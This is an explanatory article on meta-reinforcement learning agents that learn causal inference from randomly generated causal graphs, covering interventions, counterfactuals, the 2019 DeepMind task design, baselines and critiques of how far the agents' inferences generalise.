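# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that learn causal inference across randomly generated causal graphs

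## What are interventions and counterfactuals, and what is meta-reinforcement learning?

Causal inference is the study of what influences what, and of how a system would respond if someone changed part of it. Statisticians do it with explicit formulas and algorithms, but a neural network can also learn some of it by trial and error. Researchers train the network on thousands of small artificial systems, each with its own random pattern of causes and effects, and reward it for good choices. They then freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and test it on a new system. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced agents of this kind. Later researchers have changed the training signal, the size of the systems and the information the agent is given about them in advance.

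Understanding this work requires some knowledge of the mathematics of cause and effect, which defines the right answers, and of meta-reinforcement learning, the method used to train the agents.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A person's age (A) influences their weekly hours of exercise (E), and both age and exercise influence heart health (H). Drawing an arrow for each direct influence gives a causal graph with three arrows: A → E, A → H and E → H. A causal graph has no cycles, so no variable can influence itself through other variables.

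A structural causal model adds an equation and a noise term for each variable. For this example Dasgupta and colleagues use linear equations:

E = w₁A + η

H = w₂A + w₃E + ε

Each weight w is the strength of one arrow, and the noise terms η and ε stand for everything else that makes one person differ from another. *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) explains the convention that the values on the right of the equals sign determine the value on the left, not the reverse. For example, improving someone's heart does not make them younger, even though algebra allows solving the second equation for A.

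Now compare two quantities that look alike. The first, p(H | E = e), is the distribution of heart health among people who happen to exercise e hours a week. The other, p(H | do(E = e)), is the distribution that would result if someone made the whole population exercise e hours a week. Under such an intervention age no longer has any influence on exercise, so the arrow A → E disappears and the rest of the graph stays as it was. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, put the difference this way: conditioning on a variable only narrows attention to some of the cases, while intervening changes the system. Written out, the two quantities are

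p(H | E = e) = Σₐ p(H | e, a) p(a | e)

p(H | do(E = e)) = Σₐ p(H | e, a) p(a)

The second line, the adjustment formula, follows from what the intervention leaves unchanged. Making people exercise does not change anyone's age, so p(a) stays the same. It also does not change how a heart responds to a given age and amount of exercise, so p(H | e, a) stays the same. Because the intervention cuts the link between age and exercise, the formula weights each age by its share of the whole population, p(a), rather than its share of those who exercise, p(a | e).

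As an invented example, suppose half the population is young and half is old, and that 80% of the young exercise but only 20% of the old do. Suppose also that 90% of young exercisers have good heart health, compared with 80% of young non-exercisers, 60% of old exercisers and 50% of old non-exercisers. The rate of good heart health is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 84% among all exercisers and 56% among all non-exercisers, a gap of 28 points. The adjustment formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 75% if everyone exercised and 65% if nobody did. Exercise raises the rate by 10 points, and the other 18 points of the gap arise because exercisers are younger on average.

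The correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a drug study with 700 patients. About 78% of those who took the drug recovered, against about 83% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. But women recovered less often than men whether or not they took it, and far more women than men took it. Adjusting for gender gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without.

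Age in one example and gender in the other are confounders, which cause little trouble if they have been recorded. If nobody has recorded age, the terms p(a) and p(H | e, a) are missing and the formula can't be used. In a linear model, the slope estimated from the data then mixes the true effect with the hidden confounder's contribution, and more data of the same sort will not separate them. Other measured variables can sometimes stand in for the missing one, but Dasgupta and colleagues note that for many graphs the only way to learn the effect is to intervene by setting E from outside and observing H. This works because the intervention removes the influence of age on exercise, even if nobody has measured age.

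The kind of data an investigator can get therefore matters. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a companion workshop paper by Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019), illustrates the options with smoking and cancer. An investigator can observe a random set of people, select people who smoke heavily or not at all (conditional samples), or run a trial that assigns people to smoke or not. Conditional samples are more informative than random ones because the values are extreme, but the people in them still chose whether to smoke, so a hidden confounder distorts the comparison just as before.

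### Two graphs, one set of data

Using the adjustment formula requires knowing the causal graph, which often can't be determined from observational data alone. For example, a chain, X → Y → Z, produces data with probability p(x) p(y | x) p(z | y), and a fork, X ← Y → Z, produces data with probability p(y) p(x | y) p(z | y). Since p(x) p(y | x) and p(y) p(x | y) both equal the joint probability of x and y, every chain has a corresponding fork that produces exactly the same distribution of data. In both graphs, X and Z are correlated, but not among cases that share a value of Y.

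Models that agree in this way are observationally equivalent, but *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives examples of such models that are not interventionally equivalent. Here, a single experiment is enough to tell the chain from the fork, because setting X affects Y only in the chain.

A third arrangement, the collider X → Y ← Z, can be detected in observational data because it makes X and Z independent of each other. Verma and Pearl (1990) generalised this in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showing that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. A group of equivalent graphs is now called a Markov equivalence class, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still characterises it by the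 1990 theorem.

The theorem requires that the weights and noise levels be free to take any value. Suppose every weight is 1 and every noise term has variance 1. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 3 in the chain, and 2, 1 and 2 in the fork, so anyone who knows these weights and noise levels can tell the two apart from observations alone. For the same reason, observations of artificial systems with equal noise at every variable, like those in the 2019 study, contain some information about the arrows.

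### Three kinds of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what seeing one thing implies about another, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Intervention questions concern the result of an action, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. He argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, however large the data set.

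The adjustment formula derives the effect of an intervention from observations, but it also requires the graph, which is causal knowledge that somebody has to supply. Without further knowledge about how the system works, observations can at best narrow the graph down to an equivalence class.

Counterfactual questions have a standard three-step answer, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls abduction, action and prediction. Let the equation for heart health be

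H = 2E − A + ε

where E is hours of exercise a week, A is decades past the age of forty, and H is a score above or below some reference. A woman of sixty exercises one hour a week and has a score of −3. What would her score have been with four hours?

- Abduction: without noise the equation gives 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. Her actual score was −3, so her noise term ε was −3.
- Action: set E to 4, and discard the equation that normally determines how much she exercises.
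- Prediction: keep her ε and compute again. 2 × 4 − 2 − 3 = 3.

If sixty-year-olds in general exercised four hours, the answer would be 6 on average, because ε averages zero. The answer for this woman is 3 because we inferred her ε from what we observed about her. When the evidence does not determine the noise exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution over its possible values, and the other two steps work the same way.

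Experiments cannot always answer counterfactual questions. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would have recovered. A trial would give the same recovery rates in both cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Pearl notes that in linear systems, if experiments can reveal the average effect, they can also reveal the expected answer to the counterfactual question. The counterfactual tests of 2019 used linear systems, which are an easier case.

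### Learning to learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and learns to favor actions that brought high reward, without ever being shown the correct action. If the agent is a neural network, it learns through many small adjustments to its weights, which takes a great deal of experience. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) cites an agent that needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. The paper attributes this difference to the human's useful expectations about how games work, which the network lacks when it starts.

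Meta-reinforcement learning gives the network such expectations by training it on many different tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, presented the version relevant here in November 2016, as did a paper by Duan's group the same month. The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. A good player uses some pulls to find out which lever is better, then keeps pulling that one.

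Wang and colleagues gave the machine new random probabilities at the start of every episode and kept them fixed for 100 pulls. Their network was recurrent, meaning it carried an internal state, its memory, from each step to the next. At each pull it received its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the pull. They trained it for 20,000 episodes. Because the better lever changes from one episode to the next, the network earns more reward if its weights store a procedure for finding that lever rather than which lever it is. The procedure needs the last action and last reward as input.

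The network therefore learns in two ways. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over thousands of episodes. In the inner loop, the network uses its memory to learn about the current machine within a single episode, even when its weights are fixed. To check this, Wang's group froze the weights, cleared the memory before each episode and tested the network on 300 new machines. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but somewhat more than Gittins indices, the optimal solution. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance.

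How well the inner loop generalizes depends on the training distribution, the collection of tasks from which the training episodes come. In another experiment, the two levers' payout probabilities always added up to one, so a bad left lever meant a good right lever. Networks trained on these machines did better on them than networks trained on unrelated levers, because they had learned to use the connection, but they did worse on machines with unrelated levers. The training and test tasks did not have to match exactly, though. Networks trained on easy pairs, where the levers paid out 10% and 90% of the time, also did well on hard pairs, where they paid out 40% and 60% of the time.

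A further experiment comes closer to scientific practice. Of eleven levers, nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which lever gave 5. An episode lasted five pulls. The trained network pulled the informative lever first, giving up immediate reward, and then went straight to the lever that gave 5. It learned this strategy because it earned more reward over the whole episode, although nobody had programmed it to seek information.

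Duan and colleagues used the same approach and described the training distribution as a prior, a set of expectations that training builds into the network. Their network did slightly better than an approximation of the Gittins method with 10 levers and 100 pulls, collecting 83.5 on average against 82.8, but worse with 50 levers and 500 pulls, collecting 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained a network of the same design to imitate the Gittins player, and it caught up. The network could therefore carry out a better procedure than the one it had learned from reward, which means the outer loop was the weak point.

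The method is still in use. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes it among "black box" methods, in which a network learns by processing its history, and lists transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, as an alternative to recurrent networks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. Dasgupta and colleagues kept the recurrent network and both loops but replaced the slot machine with a random causal graph.

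## How is an agent trained and tested on random causal graphs?

Each episode in the 2019 experiments lasts five steps and uses a newly drawn causal graph. During the first four steps, the information phase, the agent gathers data on the graph. In the fifth, the quiz phase, it has to predict the result of an intervention on that graph, and its reward depends on the prediction.

### Drawing a graph

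Dasgupta and colleagues gave every graph five variables, called nodes, numbered from 1 to 5. An arrow can run only from a lower number to a higher one, so no graph has a cycle and there are ten possible arrows. The researchers drew a weight of −1, 0 or 1 for each possible arrow with equal probability, where 0 means there is no arrow. This makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally likely graphs, which on average contain two thirds of the possible arrows.

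The value of a node is the weighted sum of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) plus noise:

Xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢXⱼ + εᵢ

The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A node without parents, called a root, consists of noise alone.

Node 1 is always a root, since no arrow can lead to it, and the agent never sees its value. It is meant to act as a hidden confounder, and in eight out of nine graphs it has arrows to at least two of the four visible nodes.

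### The rules of an episode

The agent has an information action and a quiz action for each of the four visible nodes, eight actions in total. In the standard version of the task, an information action is an intervention that sets the chosen node to 5. The agent then sees the values of all the visible nodes.

The value 5 is far outside the normal range. Roots are rarely more than a few tenths from zero, and even when all ten arrows in a graph have weight 1, the last node has a standard deviation of only 0.93. The effects of an intervention are therefore easy to distinguish from the noise, and a single sample is nearly enough to determine them. The agent gets four information steps because, without noise, working out the structure generally takes one intervention on each visible node.

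For the quiz, the environment picks a visible node at random and sets it to −5. The agent receives a marker for this node along with its last observation of the information phase. It then picks a node with a quiz action and receives that node's value as its reward. To do well, the agent has to predict which other nodes the intervention will raise.

If the agent takes a quiz action during the information phase, it loses 10 points and sees only a sample from the graph with no intervention. It also loses 10 points if it takes an information action during the quiz. The information phase has no other rewards, so an experiment raises the agent's score only if it helps the agent in the quiz.

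### A worked episode

Call the hidden root H and the visible nodes A, B, C and D, and suppose the graph has seven arrows:

- A → B (+1) and H → B (+1)
- B → C (−1), A → C (+1) and H → C (+1)
- A → D (−1) and H → D (−1)

As equations, with H and A consisting of noise alone, this is

B = A + H + ε_B

C = −B + A + H + ε_C

D = −A − H + ε_D

Suppose the agent sets each visible node once. On average it will see these values:

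| Intervention | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| do(B = 5) | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| do(C = 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| do(D = 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

H averages zero in every row because the agent cannot set it. Setting A to 5 raises B to 5 and lowers D to −5. C receives +5 directly from A and −5 through B, and the two cancel. Setting B to 5 removes the arrows from A and H into B, so A stays at 0, and C falls to −5. D has no arrow from B, so it also stays at 0. C and D have no outgoing arrows, so setting either changes nothing else. The readings differ from these averages by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.17.

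These four rows are enough to work out every arrow between visible nodes. The second row shows that B → C has a weight of −1 and that there is no arrow from B to D. The first row shows that A → B has a weight of +1 and A → D has a weight of −1. In that row, B rose by 5, which by itself would have lowered C by 5, but C did not change, so there must be a direct arrow A → C of weight +1 to make up the difference. The arrows from H do not affect the averages, and the agent does not need them because H also averages zero in the quiz.

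Now the environment sets B to −5. A and H stay at 0 on average, so C = −(−5) + 0 + 0 = 5 and D = 0. The right choice is C, for a reward of about 5.

An agent that relied on correlation would choose differently. It would ask what C and D tend to be in cases where B happens to be −5. For normally distributed variables with mean zero, the expected value of Y when X = x is

E[Y | X = x] = x · Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

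B is the sum of three independent terms, A, H and ε_B, each with variance 0.01, so its variance is 0.03. Substituting the equation for B into the one for C gives C = −ε_B + ε_C. The only term C shares with B is ε_B, with opposite sign, so their covariance is −0.01. D shares both A and H with B, again with opposite sign, for a covariance of −0.02. The predictions are then

C: −5 × (−0.01 / 0.03) = 1.67

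D: −5 × (−0.02 / 0.03) = 3.33

If B is −5 in the untouched system, the most likely explanation is that A, H and ε_B are each −1.67. Low values of A and H would raise D to 3.33 and lower C from 5 to 1.67, so correlation favours D. In the quiz, however, the environment sets B from outside, so its low value carries no information about A or H. D then has an expected value of 0, and C has an expected value of 5.

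An agent can also answer the quiz without working out the graph, by using a lookup strategy. It recalls the values it saw in the information phase and reverses their signs. This works because the equations are linear, so changing the intervention from 5 to −5 only reverses the signs of the other values. For example, the row for do(B = 5) had C at −5 and D at 0, so the quiz values are 5 and 0. Dasgupta and colleagues used −5 in the quiz so that an agent could not succeed by memorising the information phase, but they point out this relation in the workshop paper.

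### The network and its training

The agent is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it discards. It has 192 units, which comes to roughly 160,000 adjustable weights. At each step it receives 17 numbers:

- the values of the four visible nodes
- four numbers that mark the quiz node, all zero until the last information step
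- eight numbers that mark its previous action
- its previous reward

The network produces a score for each of the eight actions. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them. A ninth output estimates future reward.

The researchers trained the network with asynchronous advantage actor-critic, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The actor is the network's action probabilities, and the critic is its reward estimate. Suppose the estimate before the quiz in the worked episode is 1. If the agent picks C and receives 5, the reward is 4 higher than estimated, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that choice more likely in similar circumstances. If the agent picks D and receives 0, the reward is 1 lower than estimated, so the algorithm makes that choice less likely.

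Information actions get credit in the same way, although the reward comes later. The algorithm discounts rewards by a factor of 0.93 per step, so an intervention at the first step gets credit for 0.93⁴, or about 75%, of the quiz reward. The agent never sees the graph or receives corrections to its beliefs about the arrows, so it learns about causes only because doing so raises its quiz reward.

The training loss combines the actor's term, the critic's error with a weight of 0.05, and an entropy term that favours varied actions. The weight of the entropy term falls from 0.25 to 0, so the agent tries a wider range of actions early in training than later. The learning rate falls from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0. The optimiser is RMSProp, with ε = 10⁻⁵, momentum 0.9 and decay 0.95. Dasgupta and colleagues chose the learning rate, the discount and the number of units with a coarse search over two to four values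 of each.

Training ran for ten million steps, with 1,024 copies of the environment in a batch. If the ten million counts each copy's steps separately, the agent trained on two million episodes, or about 34 for each graph in the training set. If each step advanced all 1,024 copies at once, it trained on about a thousand times as many. In both cases, the agent saw the same graphs many times, with new noise and different quiz nodes.

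### Different data for the same network

Dasgupta's group trained several agents with this network. The agents differ in what they see during the information phase:

- Observational agents see ordinary samples from the untouched graph, whatever action they take. One version had episodes four times as long.
- Conditional agents choose a node and see a conditional sample, in which that node happens to be 5.
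- Interventional agents choose a node and set it to 5, as in the worked episode.
- Counterfactual agents also intervene, but the noise from their last information step returns in the quiz. Their question is what would have happened at that step under the quiz intervention.

In the worked graph, interventions and conditional samples give different results when the agent selects B. An intervention gives on average A = 0, C = −5 and D = 0. A conditional sample gives A = 1.67, C = −1.67 and D = −3.33, because A and H are likely to be high when B is high. The two kinds of data agree when the agent selects A, which has no parents.

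Conditional, interventional and counterfactual agents each have a "random" counterpart, for which the environment ignores the agent's information actions and picks nodes at random. The comparison measures how much the agent gains by choosing its own data. Because random picks can repeat a node, four of them cover all four visible nodes in only 9% of episodes, and in 32% they miss the node that comes up in the quiz.

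### The held-out graphs

A fair test requires graphs that the agent did not see in training, even with different node labels. For example, swapping the names of A and B turns the chain A → B → C into B → A → C, so an agent trained on one has in effect practised on the other. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore drew 12 graphs at random and held them out, along with every graph that differs from one of them only in its node labels. They called each such group an equivalence class, which is unrelated to the Markov equivalence classes described earlier.

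The test set contains 408 graphs, about 0.7% of the total, and the other 58,641 remained available for training. The test graphs are new to the agent but closely resemble the training graphs. Changing the weight of a single arrow in a test graph can produce 20 other graphs, nearly all of which belong to the training set. The number of nodes, the possible weights, the noise level and the form of the quiz are also the same as in training. The test can therefore show that the agent did not just memorise answers for particular graphs. It provides little evidence about graphs of another size or kind, though the researchers did train and test separate agents on graphs with six nodes and on graphs with non-linear equations.

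The figure of 408 is hard to reproduce from the published description. If arrows run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, no graph has more than 30 versions, so twelve graphs would give at most 360. A graph with two separate arrows of opposite sign and an unconnected fifth node, for example, has 30. The researchers may have shuffled the labels in a way that neither paper explains.

Shuffling the node labels also affects how many interventions an agent needs. Without shuffling, the last node never influences any other, so an agent could learn during training to skip intervening on it. Three interventions would then be enough, whereas Dasgupta's group gives four as the general minimum. Their reasoning fits shuffled labels better, but someone rebuilding the task would have to decide whether to shuffle.

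### Scoring the agents

After training, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and ran the agent on each of the 408 test graphs four times, once with each visible node as the quiz node, for a total of 1,632 test episodes. Because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, they trained eight copies of each agent and reported the average reward with a 95% confidence interval.

An agent that picks nodes at random earns −5/4 = −1.25 on average, since one of the four visible nodes is at −5 and the others average zero over all graphs. An agent can raise this to about 0, without knowing the graph, by avoiding the node that the environment set. Two agents without memory scored close to these averages. One learned a fixed value for each action, regardless of its inputs, and scored −1.247. The other could see the current inputs, including the marker for the quiz node, and scored 0.080.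 Any agent that scores clearly above zero must therefore be using what it saw in the information phase.

Two other baselines give higher reference scores. The optimal associative baseline uses the exact probability distribution of the system without interventions, and picks the node with the highest expected value among cases in which the quiz node happens to be −5. Its score is the best possible for an agent that treats the quiz as a question about correlation. The optimal cause-effect baseline uses the true graph to pick the node with the highest expected value under the intervention. No agent can beat it on average without information about the noise. The agent has such information in the counterfactual quiz, so another baseline there infers the noise by abduction and adds it to the prediction.

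On the worked graph, the four ways of choosing would earn the following average rewards:

| Quiz | Random node | Any node except the one set | Correlation | True graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = −5) | −1.25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| do(B = −5) | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |
| do(C = −5) | −1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(D = −5) | −1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.94 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

Knowledge of causes helps in only one of the four quizzes. When the environment sets A, which has no parents, an agent that relies on correlation also gets the right answer. When the environment sets C or D, that agent wrongly predicts that B will rise, but the mistake doesn't lower its score because all the other nodes are at zero. A modest overall lead over the associative baseline can therefore come from a large lead in a minority of episodes, and the researchers split their results by type of quiz to check where the lead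 came from.

The associative baseline has an advantage over the agents, which have to estimate the correlations from only a few samples. Its score is the limit for associative reasoning, but someone could infer more from observational data, because equal noise gives clues about the direction of the arrows and the baseline ignores them.

In the workshop paper, Dasgupta and colleagues divided each score by the best reward achievable with exact causal reasoning, so an agent that earns that reward scores 1.0. Counterfactual agents can score above 1.0 because they can also use the noise.

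### Code and replications

Dasgupta's group does not appear to have released its code, and there seems to be no published replication of its 2019 study. The only public reimplementation found is a notebook by the GitHub user threewisemonkeys-as (2021), in *Exploration of Causal Reasoning from Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. According to its short description, which gives no results, the notebook implements the work and adds some experiments to test the central claim.

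## Can the agent tell cause from correlation without intervening?

In the 2019 paper's first experiment, neither the observational nor the conditional agents could intervene. The observational agents saw four samples before the quiz, or 19 in episodes four times as long.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that the observational agents scored above random choice and earned more reward in longer episodes. The conditional agent that picked its own nodes outperformed them and also beat the optimal associative baseline, the best possible score using correlation alone. The p-value for the gap between this agent and the baseline was 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good.

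The researchers split the test episodes by whether the quiz node had a parent, to see where the agent's lead over the baseline came from. The agent did better than the baseline only when the quiz node had a parent, which is when causal knowledge can help. In the other episodes, correlation already gives the right answer.

The agent's lead over the associative baseline also shows that it did more than look up values. In these linear graphs, reversing the signs in a conditional sample taken at 5 gives, on average, the values that go with −5 in the untouched system. The associative baseline uses those same values, so a lookup strategy could at best match it. In their workshop paper, Dasgupta and colleagues note that the conditional agent has to remember and combine several samples to predict the intervention's outcome correctly.

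In the same paper, when the quiz node had a parent, the agent beat the baseline only if no hidden confounder was involved. The agent that picked its own nodes scored slightly but significantly higher than the one that received random picks (p = 0.003), though some of that gain could come from not picking the same node twice.

### Why one sample can show the direction of an arrow

Observational data are usually not enough to determine the direction of an arrow, so the agent's success needs an explanation. Suppose a graph has two nodes, A and B, joined by a single arrow of weight 1. Both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the experiment. The agent selects B and receives a sample in which B is 5.

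If the arrow runs from B to A, then A = B + ε_A, and A averages 5.

If the arrow runs from A to B, then B = A + ε_B. The variance of A is 0.01, the variance of B is 0.02 and their covariance is 0.01, so

E[A | B = 5] = 5 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 2.5

B is the sum of two equally variable terms, so on average each accounts for half of its unusual value. A's reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. The two averages are at least 25 standard deviations apart, so one sample is enough to determine the direction. In larger graphs, other arrows also affect the readings, so the agent may need to compare several samples.

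Ordinary samples contain a much weaker version of the same clue. If the agent sees values a and b without intervening, A → B is the more likely direction whenever b is further from zero than a. This rule is right 65% of the time. Comparing the two variables' sums of squares is right 81% of the time with four samples and 98% with 19. This matches the order in which the three kinds of agent ranked.

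The inference works only because the weight and the noise levels are fixed, and the agent can learn them in training. Suppose they could take any value. Let B be the cause, with a variance of 0.02, and let

A = 0.5B + ε_A

where ε_A has a variance of 0.005. The variance of A is then 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.01, and its covariance with B is 0.01. These are the same figures as for A → B with a weight of 1. For normally distributed variables with mean zero, the variances and covariances fix the whole distribution, so the two models produce identical data and A averages 2.5 in both. No number of samples could tell them apart. The agent can take a reading of 2.5 to mean that A is the cause because training never included a weight of 0.5.

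Fixed weights help when there are few samples, but with enough data, equal noise variance suffices to identify the graph. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that in a linear system with normally distributed noise of the same variance at every variable, the distribution of the observations determines the whole graph and all the weights. The core of the proof is much as in the two-node case. If two different graphs produced the same distribution, some pair of variables would have the same other parents in both graphs but a reversed arrow between them. With those other parents held fixed, the first variable varies only with its own noise in the graph where it is the cause, but also with the second variable in the graph where it is the effect. Its variance would be larger where it is the effect, so the two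 graphs cannot produce the same distribution. The theorem also holds if the noise variances differ but their ratios are known.

Using the theorem takes far more data than the agents had. In simulations with five variables and few arrows, Peters and Bühlmann's method produced graphs with an average structural Hamming distance of 1.5 from the true graph after 100 samples, and 0.4 after 1,000. The PC algorithm, a standard method that relies only on which variables are independent of each other, averaged 3.9 and 3.0. The 2019 agents could work with four samples because they also knew the possible weights and, in the conditional version, saw extreme values.

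If the researchers did not shuffle the node labels, an agent could learn from training that the second visible node never causes the first. It would then only have to work out which arrows exist.

### What a hidden confounder changes

Peters and Bühlmann assume that every variable is observed, but the 2019 task always hides one. A hidden confounder makes the noise terms of the visible variables correlated. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances* (Peña, 2018) extends the theorem to some models with correlated noise, but no extension can cover all the graphs in this task. The following table gives average values for four small graphs, where H is the hidden node and weights are 1 unless stated otherwise.

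| Graph | A when B happens to be 5 | B when A happens to be 5 | B after do(A = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2.5 | 5 | −5 |
| B → A | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| H → A, H → B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| H → A, H → B (−1), A → B | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |

A second conditional sample separates the first graph from the third, so the fixed weights make some hidden confounders detectable. But the last two graphs have identical distributions, in which A and B each have a variance of 0.02 and their covariance is 0.01. In the fourth graph, H influences B directly and through A, and the two influences cancel, which leaves the same correlation as in the third. Observations alone cannot show the agent which graph it has, although intervening on A would lower B to −5 in one and leave it at 0 in the other.

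If arrows between the two can run only from A to B, graphs of these two kinds are equally common in training. The best available prediction for B is then the average of 0 and −5, or −2.5, the same as the prediction from correlation. In this example, even an agent that used the observations ideally would not beat the associative baseline, which fits the finding that the agent's lead disappeared in confounded episodes. The agent may also have missed inferences that were possible, as in the third graph.

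### The variance artefact in simulated graphs

The averages of 2.5 and 5 differ because B has twice the variance of A when A is the cause. In simulated systems, variance often increases from cause to effect, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced a measure of this pattern called varsortability, which is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is chance level.

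In Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations, varsortability averaged above 0.94, even though most of the simulations used unequal noise levels. They then tried a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and fits each one to those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods for recovering graphs. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, the naive method did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS did far worse than before. On real measurements of protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57.

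The 2019 graphs largely share this pattern. A node with one parent always has more variance than that parent, but a node with several parents can be an exception if their influences cancel, as C was in the worked episode.

Rescaling removes the difference in variance but leaves a trace in the correlations. In a chain of three variables with weights of 1 and equal noise, the correlation is 0.71 between the first and second variables and 0.82 between the second and third, whatever the units. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) considers graphs that contain no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. It proves that if the noise is equal, knowing that all weights are larger than 1 in size is enough to orient nearly every arrow that the equivalence class leaves open, even after rescaling. The paper proposes rescaling each variable while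 generating the data, before it influences the next one. In loop-free graphs with normally distributed noise, knowing the weights then does not help orient any more arrows.

Ormaniec and colleagues also tested AVICI, a neural network that some of the same researchers had earlier trained on simulated causal systems to predict their graphs. AVICI did better on data with the correlation pattern than on data without it, which suggests it had learned to exploit the pattern. The 2019 agents were trained similarly, on many simulated systems and with a training signal that reinforced the use of any regularity that helped.

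Later attempts to remove the artefact have had mixed results. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that one alternative data-generation method made variance fall along the arrows instead of rising, and that Ormaniec's method left a different, mild pattern. In *Composable Causality* (2026), a new benchmark for time-series data, varsortability still averaged 0.93 before rescaling. After rescaling, the leading method's margin over its best competitor fell from 0.23 to 0.05.

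In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) question whether patterns such as rising variance should count as artefacts. They argue that every method for finding causes in observational data needs assumptions, and that rising variance could be one of them, since there is evidence of it in some real data. They also suspect that benchmark designers can move artefacts around but not eliminate them. On this view, the 2019 agents made a valid inference from a strong assumption, and the inference is reliable only where that assumption holds. The assumption holds exactly in the test graphs because the researchers drew them with the same weights and noise levels as the training graphs.

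### Did the agents learn do-calculus?

Dasgupta and colleagues write in the summary of their main paper that the agents learned "to perform do-calculus". Do-calculus is Pearl's set of rules for turning an expression that contains an intervention into one that needs only observational data. The rules start from a known graph, and their results, including the adjustment formula, hold for any weights and noise levels.

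The 2019 agents worked under nearly opposite conditions. They had no graph, but they could rely on a few fixed weights and one noise level. In the two-node case, do-calculus gives different answers for A → B and B → A, and it can't determine which graph is correct. The agent can, because it has learned what a reading of 2.5 implies about the graph in its training distribution. If the true model were B → A with a weight of 0.5, the same reading would mislead it.

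The main evidence that the agent can tell cause from correlation without intervening is that it beat the baseline only when the quiz node had a parent. Its choices therefore matched the effects of interventions better than correlations do, but any procedure that gets enough of these episodes right would produce the same pattern. For example, in simple graphs the nodes that the selected node influences have values close to a multiple of 5, while its parents have some fraction of that, so an agent could gain by discounting the fractional values. Varying the weights and noise levels at test time would help to show how much the agent depends on such regularities, but neither paper reports doing this. The experiment with non-linear graphs left out the conditional agents because their samples were hard to compute.

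Research on networks trained with correct answers instead of rewards supports the view that the agent relies on learned expectations. In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated pairs of variables to identify which was the cause. It did well when the test data came from the same kind of causal model as the training data and the causal direction was identifiable in principle, but it failed to generalise to kinds of model it had not seen. They concluded that the choice of training data replaces the explicit assumptions of traditional methods.

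A more recent network comes closer to the 2019 quiz. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained it on millions of simulated causal models to predict the results of interventions from observational data alone. In six simulated case studies, it performed about as well as methods given the true graph. But they state that its predictions are formally not the result of do-calculus, and their proof that it approximates the right answer applies to the distribution of models used in training. *FADO* (2026) shows that when several models fit the observations equally well, a related network's estimate approaches an average over those models, weighted by the training distribution, like the −2.5 in the confounded example.

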